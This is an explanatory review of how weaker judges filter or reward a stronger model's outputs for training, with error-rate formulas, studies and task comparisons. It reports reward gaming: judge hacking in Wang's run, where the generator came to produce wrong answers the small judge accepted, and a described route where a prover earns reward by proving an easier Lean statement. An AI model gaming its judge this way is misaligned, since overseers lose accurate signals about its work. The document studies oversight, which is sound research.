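# When a weaker judge can curate a stronger generator's outputs into useful training data

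## What does it mean for a weaker judge to curate a stronger model's outputs?

A language model can learn from its own answers, as long as something sorts the good ones from the bad before training. Suppose a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) writes eight solutions to a school maths problem. Another model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reads each solution and answers yes or no to whether the final answer is correct. The developers keep the solutions that received a yes and train the larger model on them. The larger model is the generator and the smaller one is the judge, though a judge can also be a program or a person. Curation means choosing or weighting the generator's outputs for training without writing new ones. A judge is weaker than the generator if it would do worse at producing the answers itself.

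*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried something close to this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge solved 58.5% of 200 held-out problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter generator solved 61%. Wang used the judge's scores as a reward to train the generator, rather than discarding the rejected solutions. After 150 training steps, the generator's accuracy had fallen to 46.5%. Training with the answer key in place of the judge raised accuracy by about five points, so the judge's scores caused the drop. By the end, the judge was accepting nearly every wrong answer, a failure known as judge hacking.

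*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with an agent that repairs bugs in real software. The generator initially solved 48% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such repairs, and the judge solved 43%. At each step of a repair, the generator proposed three actions and the judge picked the one to carry out. The researchers then trained the generator on the runs whose final code passed the project's tests. Its success rate rose to 50.6%, compared with 46.8% after training on runs filtered only by the tests. These margins are small (13 tasks above the starting point and 19 above the comparison), and the judge had considerable help, since it could read the correct repair while choosing and the tests removed failed runs.

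Researchers are interested in weak judges because strong ones are scarce. A developer can ask a more capable model to grade the outputs, but Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that this is impossible for a model already at the frontier. People can also judge the outputs, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) observe in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that human feedback will have to stay accurate even as AI systems reach and then pass expert level on important tasks. A small judge also takes less compute to run, which matters because training uses the judge repeatedly.

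### From a verdict to an update

The generator samples several outputs for each prompt, the judge gives each output a verdict or a score, a rule uses those judgments to select or weight the outputs, and training makes the generator more likely to produce the favored ones. Developers may then repeat the process with the updated generator. STaR, a method from 2022, follows this pattern with an answer key as the judge. According to *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025), the model writes step-by-step reasoning for a set of questions, a filter removes the reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, the original model trains on what remains, and the cycle repeats.

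The generator's samples have to vary in quality. If it always gives the same answer to a question, or gives eight wrong ones, no judge can find a better one among them.

Many experiments stop before the training step. The judge picks the answer shown to the user, which can improve the answer's quality but doesn't change the generator. Results from this test-time selection are evidence about the judge, and only indirect evidence about how training on its choices would affect the generator.

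Song and colleagues write the selection and training steps as one formula. Let f(y|x) be the probability that the generator gives output y to prompt x, and let s(x,y) be the judge's score. Training aims at a new distribution proportional to

f(y|x) · w(s(x,y)),

where w is a rule that converts scores into weights. Filtering sets w to 1 for scores at or above a threshold and to 0 below it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model sets w to exp(s/β), where β is the size of the penalty. A large β barely changes the distribution; a small one piles nearly all the probability onto the outputs that the judge scores highest. In both cases the judge can only rescale probabilities that the generator already assigns.

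In practice selection takes four main forms, each with a usual training method.

Filtering keeps whatever the judge accepts. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make each kept output more probable given its prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a training method, rejection sampling means drawing several outputs, keeping the accepted ones and fine-tuning on them.

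If the judge gives scores, developers can use best-of-n ranking, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. Unlike a filter with a fixed threshold, it keeps an output for every prompt, even when all n are bad. The scores often come from a reward model, a language model adapted to output a number and trained on human preferences or on solutions of known correctness. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish outcome reward models, which rate the finished solution, from process reward models, which rate each step. In one of their experiments, an evaluator with 7 billion parameters ranked competition-maths solutions from a generator with 34 billion, but only at test time.

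A judge can also compare two outputs and name the better one. These preference pairs can be used to train a model with methods like direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a weak model learns from pairs that people have labelled, then labels further pairs, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The method works on any pair of responses, but it is curation in the sense used here only when the generator wrote both.

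Lastly, the judge's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator produces new outputs and training adjusts it slightly based on their scores, thousands of times. Wang used a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator writes a group of answers to the same problem, eight in Wang's runs. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose accepted answers get a reward of 1, rejected answers get 0, and the judge accepts six of the eight. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets roughly +0.6 and each rejected one −1.7. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the judge accepts all eight, every value is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem. *Is it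 RL or Data?* (2026) describes a variant, DAPO, that drops such groups and samples extra prompts to replace them.

Unlike filtering, GRPO also learns from rejected answers, and the judge has to keep marking the generator's answers as the generator changes during training. A one-off filter marks a single batch, written before the generator could adapt to the judge.

### What "weaker" can mean

Papers on this question make the judge weaker than the generator in different ways. Parameter count is the easiest measure to check, but it can mislead. Wang's small judge had about 40% of the generator's parameters but came from a newer model family, and it solved only five fewer of the 200 test problems than the generator did. Wang therefore does not treat the run as a clean test of a weaker judge. Accuracy on the task is closer to what matters, and by that measure Huang and colleagues' judge was five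 percentage points weaker than the generator.

In other cases the judge lacks information. Kenton and colleagues had AI models argue for answers before judge models that were equally strong or weaker. On the reading tasks, the judge could not see the article in question. On the maths, logic and science questions, both sides had the same material, so any handicap came from the judge's lower ability. They think differences in ability better represent the long-run problem of people judging more capable AI, since future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. They measured the judges' accuracy but did not train any model on the verdicts.

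People are weak judges when they lack time or expertise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained larger models to write maths solutions that smaller models could check, then had people check the solutions under a time limit. The reward combined the smaller model's score with the answer key, so the smaller model never had to establish correctness alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses human judges who lack knowledge of the subject under debate.

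Some researchers deliberately weaken a judge or choose a weaker one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a generator stronger than its judge. In one set of runs, the judge has its step-by-step reasoning switched off and can reply in at most fifty words, so it probably cannot solve the problems unaided. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini as checkers of hard mathematics because the newest models might solve the problems themselves. It measures the checkers' verdicts but does not train a generator on them.

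These handicaps don't determine how good a judge's verdicts are. Unit tests cannot write code and the proof checker Lean does not find proofs on its own, so both are weak judges by the definition above, yet both can give verdicts that no language model matches. A language model's verdicts also depend on how we extract them. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whether answers to science questions met specific criteria. Half the answers came from a 4-billion-parameter model and half were reference answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the verdicts of the much larger GPT-4o was 0.44 when the small model wrote its verdict out and 0.84 when a simple classifier read the verdict from the model's internal activations. The study tested only judging and did not train a generator.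 The classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels, so part of the small judge's skill came from a stronger one.

### Selecting answers and writing them

A supervisor can also help train a stronger model by writing the answers the model learns from. Amin and colleagues formalize judging and writing separately, with a quality function that indicates whether an existing response is good and a weak labeler that produces new responses, only some fraction of which need to be correct. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model becomes more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from, concerns the labeler's role.

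When a weak supervisor writes a wrong solution, the generator trains on that mistake. A weak judge selects from solutions the generator wrote, so it affects only how often each kind of example appears in the training set. A judge that could never have written a proof might therefore still improve a model that writes proofs, but it cannot supply a solution that the generator never samples.

When a question has only two possible answers, judging an answer is nearly the same task as producing one. A judge who rejects "yes" has in effect answered "no", so an experiment on such questions gives little evidence about whether judging is easier than producing.

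Amin and colleagues use "curation" more broadly, to include people rewriting a model's poor responses. In both the broad and narrow senses, curation adds a signal from outside the generator. Without that signal, repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make it worse, an effect known as model collapse.

### How to describe a judge's errors

To say how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, the true verdicts on the same outputs. Gold labels come from an answer key, an exact checker or trusted experts. The definitions in Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, are the standard ones:

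- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Some papers give the true-negative rate instead, which is one minus the FPR.
- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

At the start of Wang's training run, about half of the generator's sampled solutions were correct. Wang set the small judge's acceptance threshold so that its TPR was 0.80, which gave an FPR of 0.55. Out of 100 solutions, the judge would then accept 40 of the 50 correct ones and about 27 of the 50 wrong ones. Filtering with this judge would have produced a training set that was about 60% correct, compared with about 50% for the generator's unfiltered output.

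The wrong solutions that the judge accepts tend to look plausible. In one problem from Wang's data, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge in that run accepted the answer, even though it had 7 billion parameters, far more than the generator.

Gold labels also need care. Wang's came from a program that looks for the final number in each solution. In a check of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and the judges had accepted, the program had misread about 6%. A judge's false-positive rate on the same outputs can also change with what the label is meant to certify. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, and a true positive if only the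 answer counts.

TPR and FPR describe how the judge treats correct and wrong outputs separately. Precision also depends on the generator, because it reflects how many correct and wrong outputs the judge receives.

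## How accurate does the judge have to be?

Let a be the generator's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct before any filtering. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct outputs, so correct accepted outputs make up a·TPR of everything the generator writes. Wrong accepted outputs make up (1 − a)·FPR. Precision is the correct part of the accepted total:

precision = a·TPR / (a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR).

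If a generator gets 60 out of 100 answers right, a judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 accepts 48 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The developers keep 60 answers, of which 48 are correct, so precision rises from 0.60 before filtering to 0.80. They also throw away 12 correct answers, which wastes the computing time spent generating them but doesn't make the training set less accurate.

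The same calculation is easier to read in odds, the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the initial odds, a/(1 − a), by TPR/FPR, so it raises accuracy whenever TPR exceeds FPR. In the example, the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 0.80/0.30, about 2.67, gives 48 to 12, or 4. Youden's index, J, is TPR − FPR, which is 0.50 here. A judge with J = 0 discards outputs at random, and a judge with a negative J makes the training set worse.

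The judge can improve the data without being very accurate. If 60% of the generator's answers are correct, a judge that accepts 35% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones would produce a set in which about 64% are correct.

The judge's ability to solve the problems does not appear in the formula. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for rejection sampling on a single question, the accuracy of the accepted answers depends only on the generator's accuracy and the combinations of TPR and FPR that the judge can achieve. A judge that is bad at solving problems is therefore a bad filter only if its weakness affects those two rates. They tested this with Qwen and Llama models, but only by selecting answers at test time, without training any models.

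Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge works out its own answer and accepts the generator's when the two match. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the judge is right 55% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the judge accepts 55% of the correct answers (its TPR) and 45% of the wrong ones (its FPR). Filtering would then raise precision from 0.60 to about 0.65, even though the judge is weaker than the generator. A judge that is right 60% of the time but makes exactly the generator's mistakes would accept every answer, so precision would stay at 0.60.

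Lu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they had 21 language models judge their own and other models' solutions. Some judges were weaker than the generator and some were stronger, and no model was being trained. Judges that solved more problems tended to give more accurate verdicts overall. But they also had higher false-positive rates on solutions from their own model family, though slightly lower rates on solutions from other families.

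### Strict judges and lenient ones

A judge that gives scores has a different TPR and FPR at each acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both. Since precision depends on their ratio, a judge can reject most correct answers and still be an excellent filter. Suppose a stricter threshold gave the example judge a TPR of 0.16 and an FPR of 0.02. Precision would rise to 0.92, but the generator would have to write about 9.6 answers for each one accepted, compared with 1.7 at the original threshold.

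How much a developer can raise precision by filtering more strictly depends on the judge's highest scores. If a few wrong answers score as high as the best correct ones, precision eventually stops rising, no matter how many samples the generator draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at lenient thresholds do not reveal where this limit is. Two judges can perform identically at those thresholds, but as the threshold rises, one may stop improving while the other reaches perfect precision.

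The table below shows how several real judges would affect a generator with an accuracy of 0.60. The error rates for the language-model judge, the reward model and the answer checker come from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect judges. The last two columns follow from the formula. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Precision | Share kept |
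|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wang's 0.6-billion-parameter judge, GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The language-model judge is close to the one in the worked example, so those numbers are realistic. The reward model has only a slightly higher J, but it is a far better filter because it accepts so few wrong answers. The test probably overstates its accuracy, though, because researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

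### Measuring the improvement

Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and the generator's original accuracy the verifier gain. In the worked example it is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A little algebra gives another way to write it:

verifier gain = a(1 − a)·J / (share accepted).

With the example's numbers, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.20. The sign depends only on J. The factor a(1 − a) is small when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because the judge then has little to separate.

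To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues paired each of 12 models with every model in the set, including itself, which gave 144 generator–judge pairs. They did no training. At test time, the generator kept answering until the judge accepted an answer or the generator had made ten attempts. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

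Song and colleagues' generation–verification gap is a more general measure. It allows any numerical measure of quality in place of correct and wrong, and any rule for turning scores into weights in place of a filter. Write Q(f) for the average quality of the generator's outputs, and f_w for the reweighted distribution that training aims at. Then

gap = Q(f_w) − Q(f).

If a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0, filtering makes the gap equal to the verifier gain for a single question. Over many questions, the two can differ because Song and colleagues reweight the answers to each question separately.

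Suppose the generator gets one question right 95% of the time and another 25% of the time, an average of 60%. The judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 on both. If developers sample equally from both questions and pool every answer the judge accepts, precision is 0.80, as before. If they keep one accepted answer per question, precision is 0.98 on the easy question and 0.47 on the hard one, an average of 0.73. The pooled set has higher precision partly because it contains more answers to the easy question. The judge's error rates may also differ between questions, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates success for each task before averaging.

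A generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the distance to a perfect score. For a single question with the example's numbers, the relative gap is 0.20/0.40, or one half.

They name three conditions that have to hold before any of this improves the generator:

- The generator's outputs must vary in quality.
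- The judge's scores must be informative. The gap is certain to be positive if, on every question, better outputs tend to get more weight. For a filter, that means J above zero.
- The update must be faithful, so that the trained model performs about as well as the reweighted distribution it learns from.

If the update falls short of that distribution by at most ε, the trained model improves by at least the gap minus ε. Song and colleagues warn against inferring a better judge from a higher test score. Fine-tuning can raise the score just by teaching the model to present its answers in the required format.

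### When training removes the remaining mistakes

A model trained on many filtered answers can end up more accurate than the answers themselves, because their errors can average out across examples. If the model instead imitated the answers faithfully, it would inherit their errors, so training on answers that are 80% correct would produce a model that is 80% correct.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a theorem about the extreme case. A generator assigns one of two labels to each example and gets a share p of them wrong. A judge keeps correctly labelled examples at the rate TPR and wrongly labelled ones at the rate FPR. A new linear classifier (a model that separates two classes with a flat boundary) then trains on what is left. As the number of examples grows without limit, the classifier's accuracy becomes 100% if p is below

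1 / (1 + FPR/TPR),

and 0% if p is above it. Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier. With the judge from the worked example, the breakdown point is 1/(1 + 0.30/0.80) = 0.727. The generator could mislabel up to 72.7% of the examples and the new classifier would still learn the right rule. With no judge the breakdown point is 0.5, and with a perfect judge it is 1.

The breakdown point is the label error rate at which precision equals one half, which here is 0.727. At that rate, accepted examples with correct labels make up 0.273 × 0.80 ≈ 0.22 of all examples, and accepted examples with wrong labels make up 0.727 × 0.30 ≈ 0.22. Below that rate, most accepted examples have correct labels.

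With only two labels, every mistake supports the exact opposite of the correct rule. Given unlimited data, the classifier learns whichever of these two rules matches most of the labels. It learns the correct rule perfectly if even a slight majority of the labels are correct, but learns the reverse and gets everything wrong if most of them are wrong.

The jump from perfect to zero accuracy depends on the proof's assumptions that examples of the same class look almost alike to the classifier and that the judge errs on each one independently. Feng and colleagues expect perfect accuracy only with unlimited data, and their experiments with finite data produced accuracies between those extremes.

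Open-ended answers also behave differently from binary labels. Wrong answers to a maths problem may be scattered over dozens of numbers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when precision is below one half. But if the accepted mistakes all concern one type of problem, a model can learn the mistake for that type even when overall precision is high.

The theorem also shows that filtering can improve the data, but not enough for training to succeed. With the same judge, a generator that is right 20% of the time would yield a training set that is 40% correct. In Feng and colleagues' setting, a classifier trained on that set would still learn the wrong rule.

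### When the verdicts are rewards

In reinforcement learning, the generator also learns from the answers the judge rejects, so precision is no longer the right measure of the judge's accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how random errors by the judge affect GRPO.

If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is J, and after GRPO's scaling by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, a correct answer's average advantage over a wrong one is J/σ. Let p be the probability that the generator answers a given problem wrongly. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes during training at the rate

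dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment. Every factor other than J is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, training has no systematic effect. A fuller version of the model, with many kinds of correct and wrong answers, leads to the same conclusion.

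The size of J affects how fast the generator improves. Rad and colleagues estimate that a judge with J = 0.5, like the one in the worked example, needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect judge. This estimate is rough because σ also depends on the judge's errors and changes as the generator improves. Late in training, the generator's error rate falls in proportion to 1/t² under a perfect judge, where t is the number of steps, but only in proportion to 1/t under a judge that sometimes rejects correct answers, so training with the imperfect judge eventually takes well over twice as many steps.

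Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped some verdicts at random to create judges with chosen error rates. The judge was weaker than the generator, as unit tests always are. Training ran for 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on 594 held-out problems, where the generator started at about 12.8%. The precision column, calculated from that starting accuracy, gives the share of accepted programs that would have been correct if the judge had served as a filter.

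| TPR | FPR | J | Precision as a filter | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.11 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 14.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The generator also improved under two judges whose accepted programs would have been mostly wrong. Reinforcement learning can work with such a judge because correct programs still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average, and the generator doesn't have to imitate everything the judge accepts.

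The evidence that J affects only the speed is weaker. After the same number of steps, generators trained with noisier judges were less accurate, and Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to show whether these generators would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also more severe than such a small negative value might suggest. The researchers think overlong programs may have contributed, because the training software cut them off and gave them no reward, which would have lowered the effective J further.

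Of the two judges with J = 0.3, the one that rejected 70% of correct programs but accepted no wrong ones finished 1.4 points ahead of the one that accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones. That is about eight of the 594 problems. The σ in Rad and colleagues' equation explains this gap better than the late-training rates they connect it to, because those rates favor the judge that did worse. When few programs are correct, a judge that accepts no wrong ones rewards few programs, so σ is small and each reward carries more weight. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for that judge and 0.7 for the other.

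These runs left out a penalty that many developers add to keep the generator from drifting away from the starting model. According to the same theory, training with the penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If the judge has a lower J, the generator ends up less accurate, and more training does not make up the difference.

### What the theory assumes

As with filtering, the generator has to produce a correct answer at least occasionally. If p is exactly 1, the equation gives no change.

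Rad and colleagues' experiment also kept the error rates fixed. Their equation allows J to change, but it then gives only the direction of learning at that moment, so a positive J at the start of training doesn't guarantee improvement by the end. Wang's small judge started with J = 0.25, which predicts slow improvement, but the generator got worse as the judge came to accept nearly every wrong answer.

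Random flips are also a mild kind of error. Each wrong program had the same chance of acceptance, so the generator could not learn to write a kind that the judge accepts more often. Even random errors affect some models more than expected. *Checking the Checkers* reports a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training on clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

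*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on naturally occurring errors, using unit tests that let some faulty programs pass. J was above zero, and the share of reward going to false positives did not grow in any of the three families of runs, so the theory held on average. But the errors were concentrated on particular tasks, and close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to ones with real bugs.

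### Estimating the error rates

To measure a judge's accuracy, developers need gold labels for a sample of the generator's outputs. If the generator is right 60% of the time, a sample of 500 will contain about 300 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones.

Suppose the judge accepted 60 of the 200 wrong outputs, for an FPR of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200),

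or 0.30 ± 0.06. If we hold the generator's accuracy at 0.60 and the TPR at 0.80, precision lies somewhere between 0.77 and 0.84. Uncertainty in the TPR widens this range only slightly. With equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, the FPR would account for about nine-tenths of the uncertainty in the odds, so extra labels on wrong outputs are worth more than extra labels on correct ones.

The simple interval is unreliable when a judge makes very few mistakes. If the judge accepted none of the 200 wrong outputs, the formula would give an FPR of zero with no uncertainty. To correct for this, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each group before calculating the rates. They also suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten correct and ten wrong outputs, and using the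 result to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

Once developers know the rates, they can estimate the generator's accuracy from the judge's verdicts alone:

a = (share accepted − FPR) / J.

In the example this is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.50 = 0.60. The formula comes from medical testing, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the share accepted. An error of one percentage point in that share shifts the estimate by two points when J is 0.5 and by ten when J is 0.1.

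Lee and colleagues show that the method still works if the generator's accuracy changes while the judge's error rates stay the same. If the error rates change, its estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.30 to 0.55 during training while the generator's accuracy stayed at 60%. The judge would accept 70% of the answers, and a developer using the old rates would conclude that accuracy had risen to 80%.

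A judge's error rates can differ a lot between two generators, even on the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two large models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, to judge answers from two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. On maths, Gemma 4's J was nearly the same for both generators, at 0.64 and 0.67, but on biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both generators led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. The study did not train any model on the verdicts.

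For this reason, *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring J on the generator's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and reporting it with an interval. For example, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because that interval includes zero, a developer could not tell whether filtering with that judge would make the training set better or worse.

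## On which tasks is judging easier than producing?

A judge's error rates depend on the task as well as on the generator. In Fiedler's study, Gemma 4 was a better judge of maths answers than of biology answers. This may be partly because a maths solution contains much of the evidence a judge needs, while a remembered fact contains almost none.

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find the answer, 83 × 97, but anyone shown that answer can confirm it with one multiplication. Computer scientists call short, quickly checked evidence like this a certificate.

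Other tasks have rules that a judge can apply without knowing how to find a solution. A judge can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Even when nobody can write down the rules, a judge may be able to tell which of two attempts is better. For example, comparing two drawings of a horse takes less skill than drawing one.

Judging can also be easier for a language model because a verdict is shorter than an answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note that a judge may only need to choose between "true" and "false", while a generator has to produce a sequence of tokens, with a chance of error at each one.

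None of this helps much when the evidence isn't in the answer itself. The word "Canberra" doesn't show that it is the capital of Australia, so the judge has to know that already or look it up. The table below orders tasks by how much information the judge has to supply.

| Task | What the judge needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that applies the rules of logic | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim |
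| Puzzles | The rules, applied without a slip | Nothing, if it applies them correctly |
| Code with tests | A computer to run the tests | Bugs that the tests don't trigger |
| Maths with final answers | An answer key, or the ability to follow each step | With a key, bad reasoning that ends in the right answer; without one, subtle errors |
| Factual recall | Knowledge of the fact | Wrong answers that sound familiar |
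| Open-ended writing and research | Taste, expertise and sometimes new experiments | Flaws that don't show in the text |

### Formal proof

The mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer generally does the checking (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a person or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

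The kernel doesn't need to understand a proof to check it, so it can judge proofs far longer than any person could read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

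The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics). According to their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Several checking programs, written independently and in different programming languages, then accepted that file. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Repeating the check was worthwhile because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof.

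This tested only the judge, and no model was trained on its verdicts. When the question is only whether some code proves a given formal statement, Lean's false-positive rate is as close to zero as any judge's.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally adds the condition that the number is less than 1. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof.

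In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version. After Alpöge's release, the community used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement.

Other AI-written proofs need the same check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, discussed them in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gave a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a lesser result, Corollary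 5.4. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it stated their main theorems.

If a generator wrote both the statement and the proof during training, and its reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, it could earn that reward by proving an easier statement than the one intended. Developers can avoid this by supplying the statement themselves. Someone then has to check that statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

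### Puzzles

Sudoku seems ideal for a weak judge because its rules fit in a few lines. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 puzzles in which each row, column and 2×2 box of a 4×4 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Each model judged its own solutions, so the judge was as strong as the generator, and the researchers filtered the outputs but did not train on them. The table gives results for the Qwen-2 models on Sudoku, GSM8K (maths problems) and Natural Questions (trivia). Accuracy is measured before filtering, and the gap is the change in accuracy after filtering, in percentage points.

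| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K accuracy | Gap | Sudoku accuracy | Gap | Natural Questions accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | +3.4 | 0.7% | −0.1 | 6.5% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | +5.3 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | +4.7 | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | +0.8 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | +2.4 | 8.8% | +17.0 | 41.5% | +0.3 |

Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest became more accurate on Sudoku after filtering. Its accuracy nearly tripled, but about three-quarters of the selected solutions were still wrong. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, while Llama-2 70B, which is the same size, fell from 0.86% correct before filtering to roughly zero after it.

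We can't infer from computational complexity theory whether a particular language model will check a small Sudoku grid correctly, although the theory might lead us to expect that it would. Generalized Sudoku, in which the grid can be any size, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such puzzle quickly as the grid grows, whereas the time needed to check a solution grows only modestly. But this comparison is limited to algorithms that make no mistakes, on ever larger grids.

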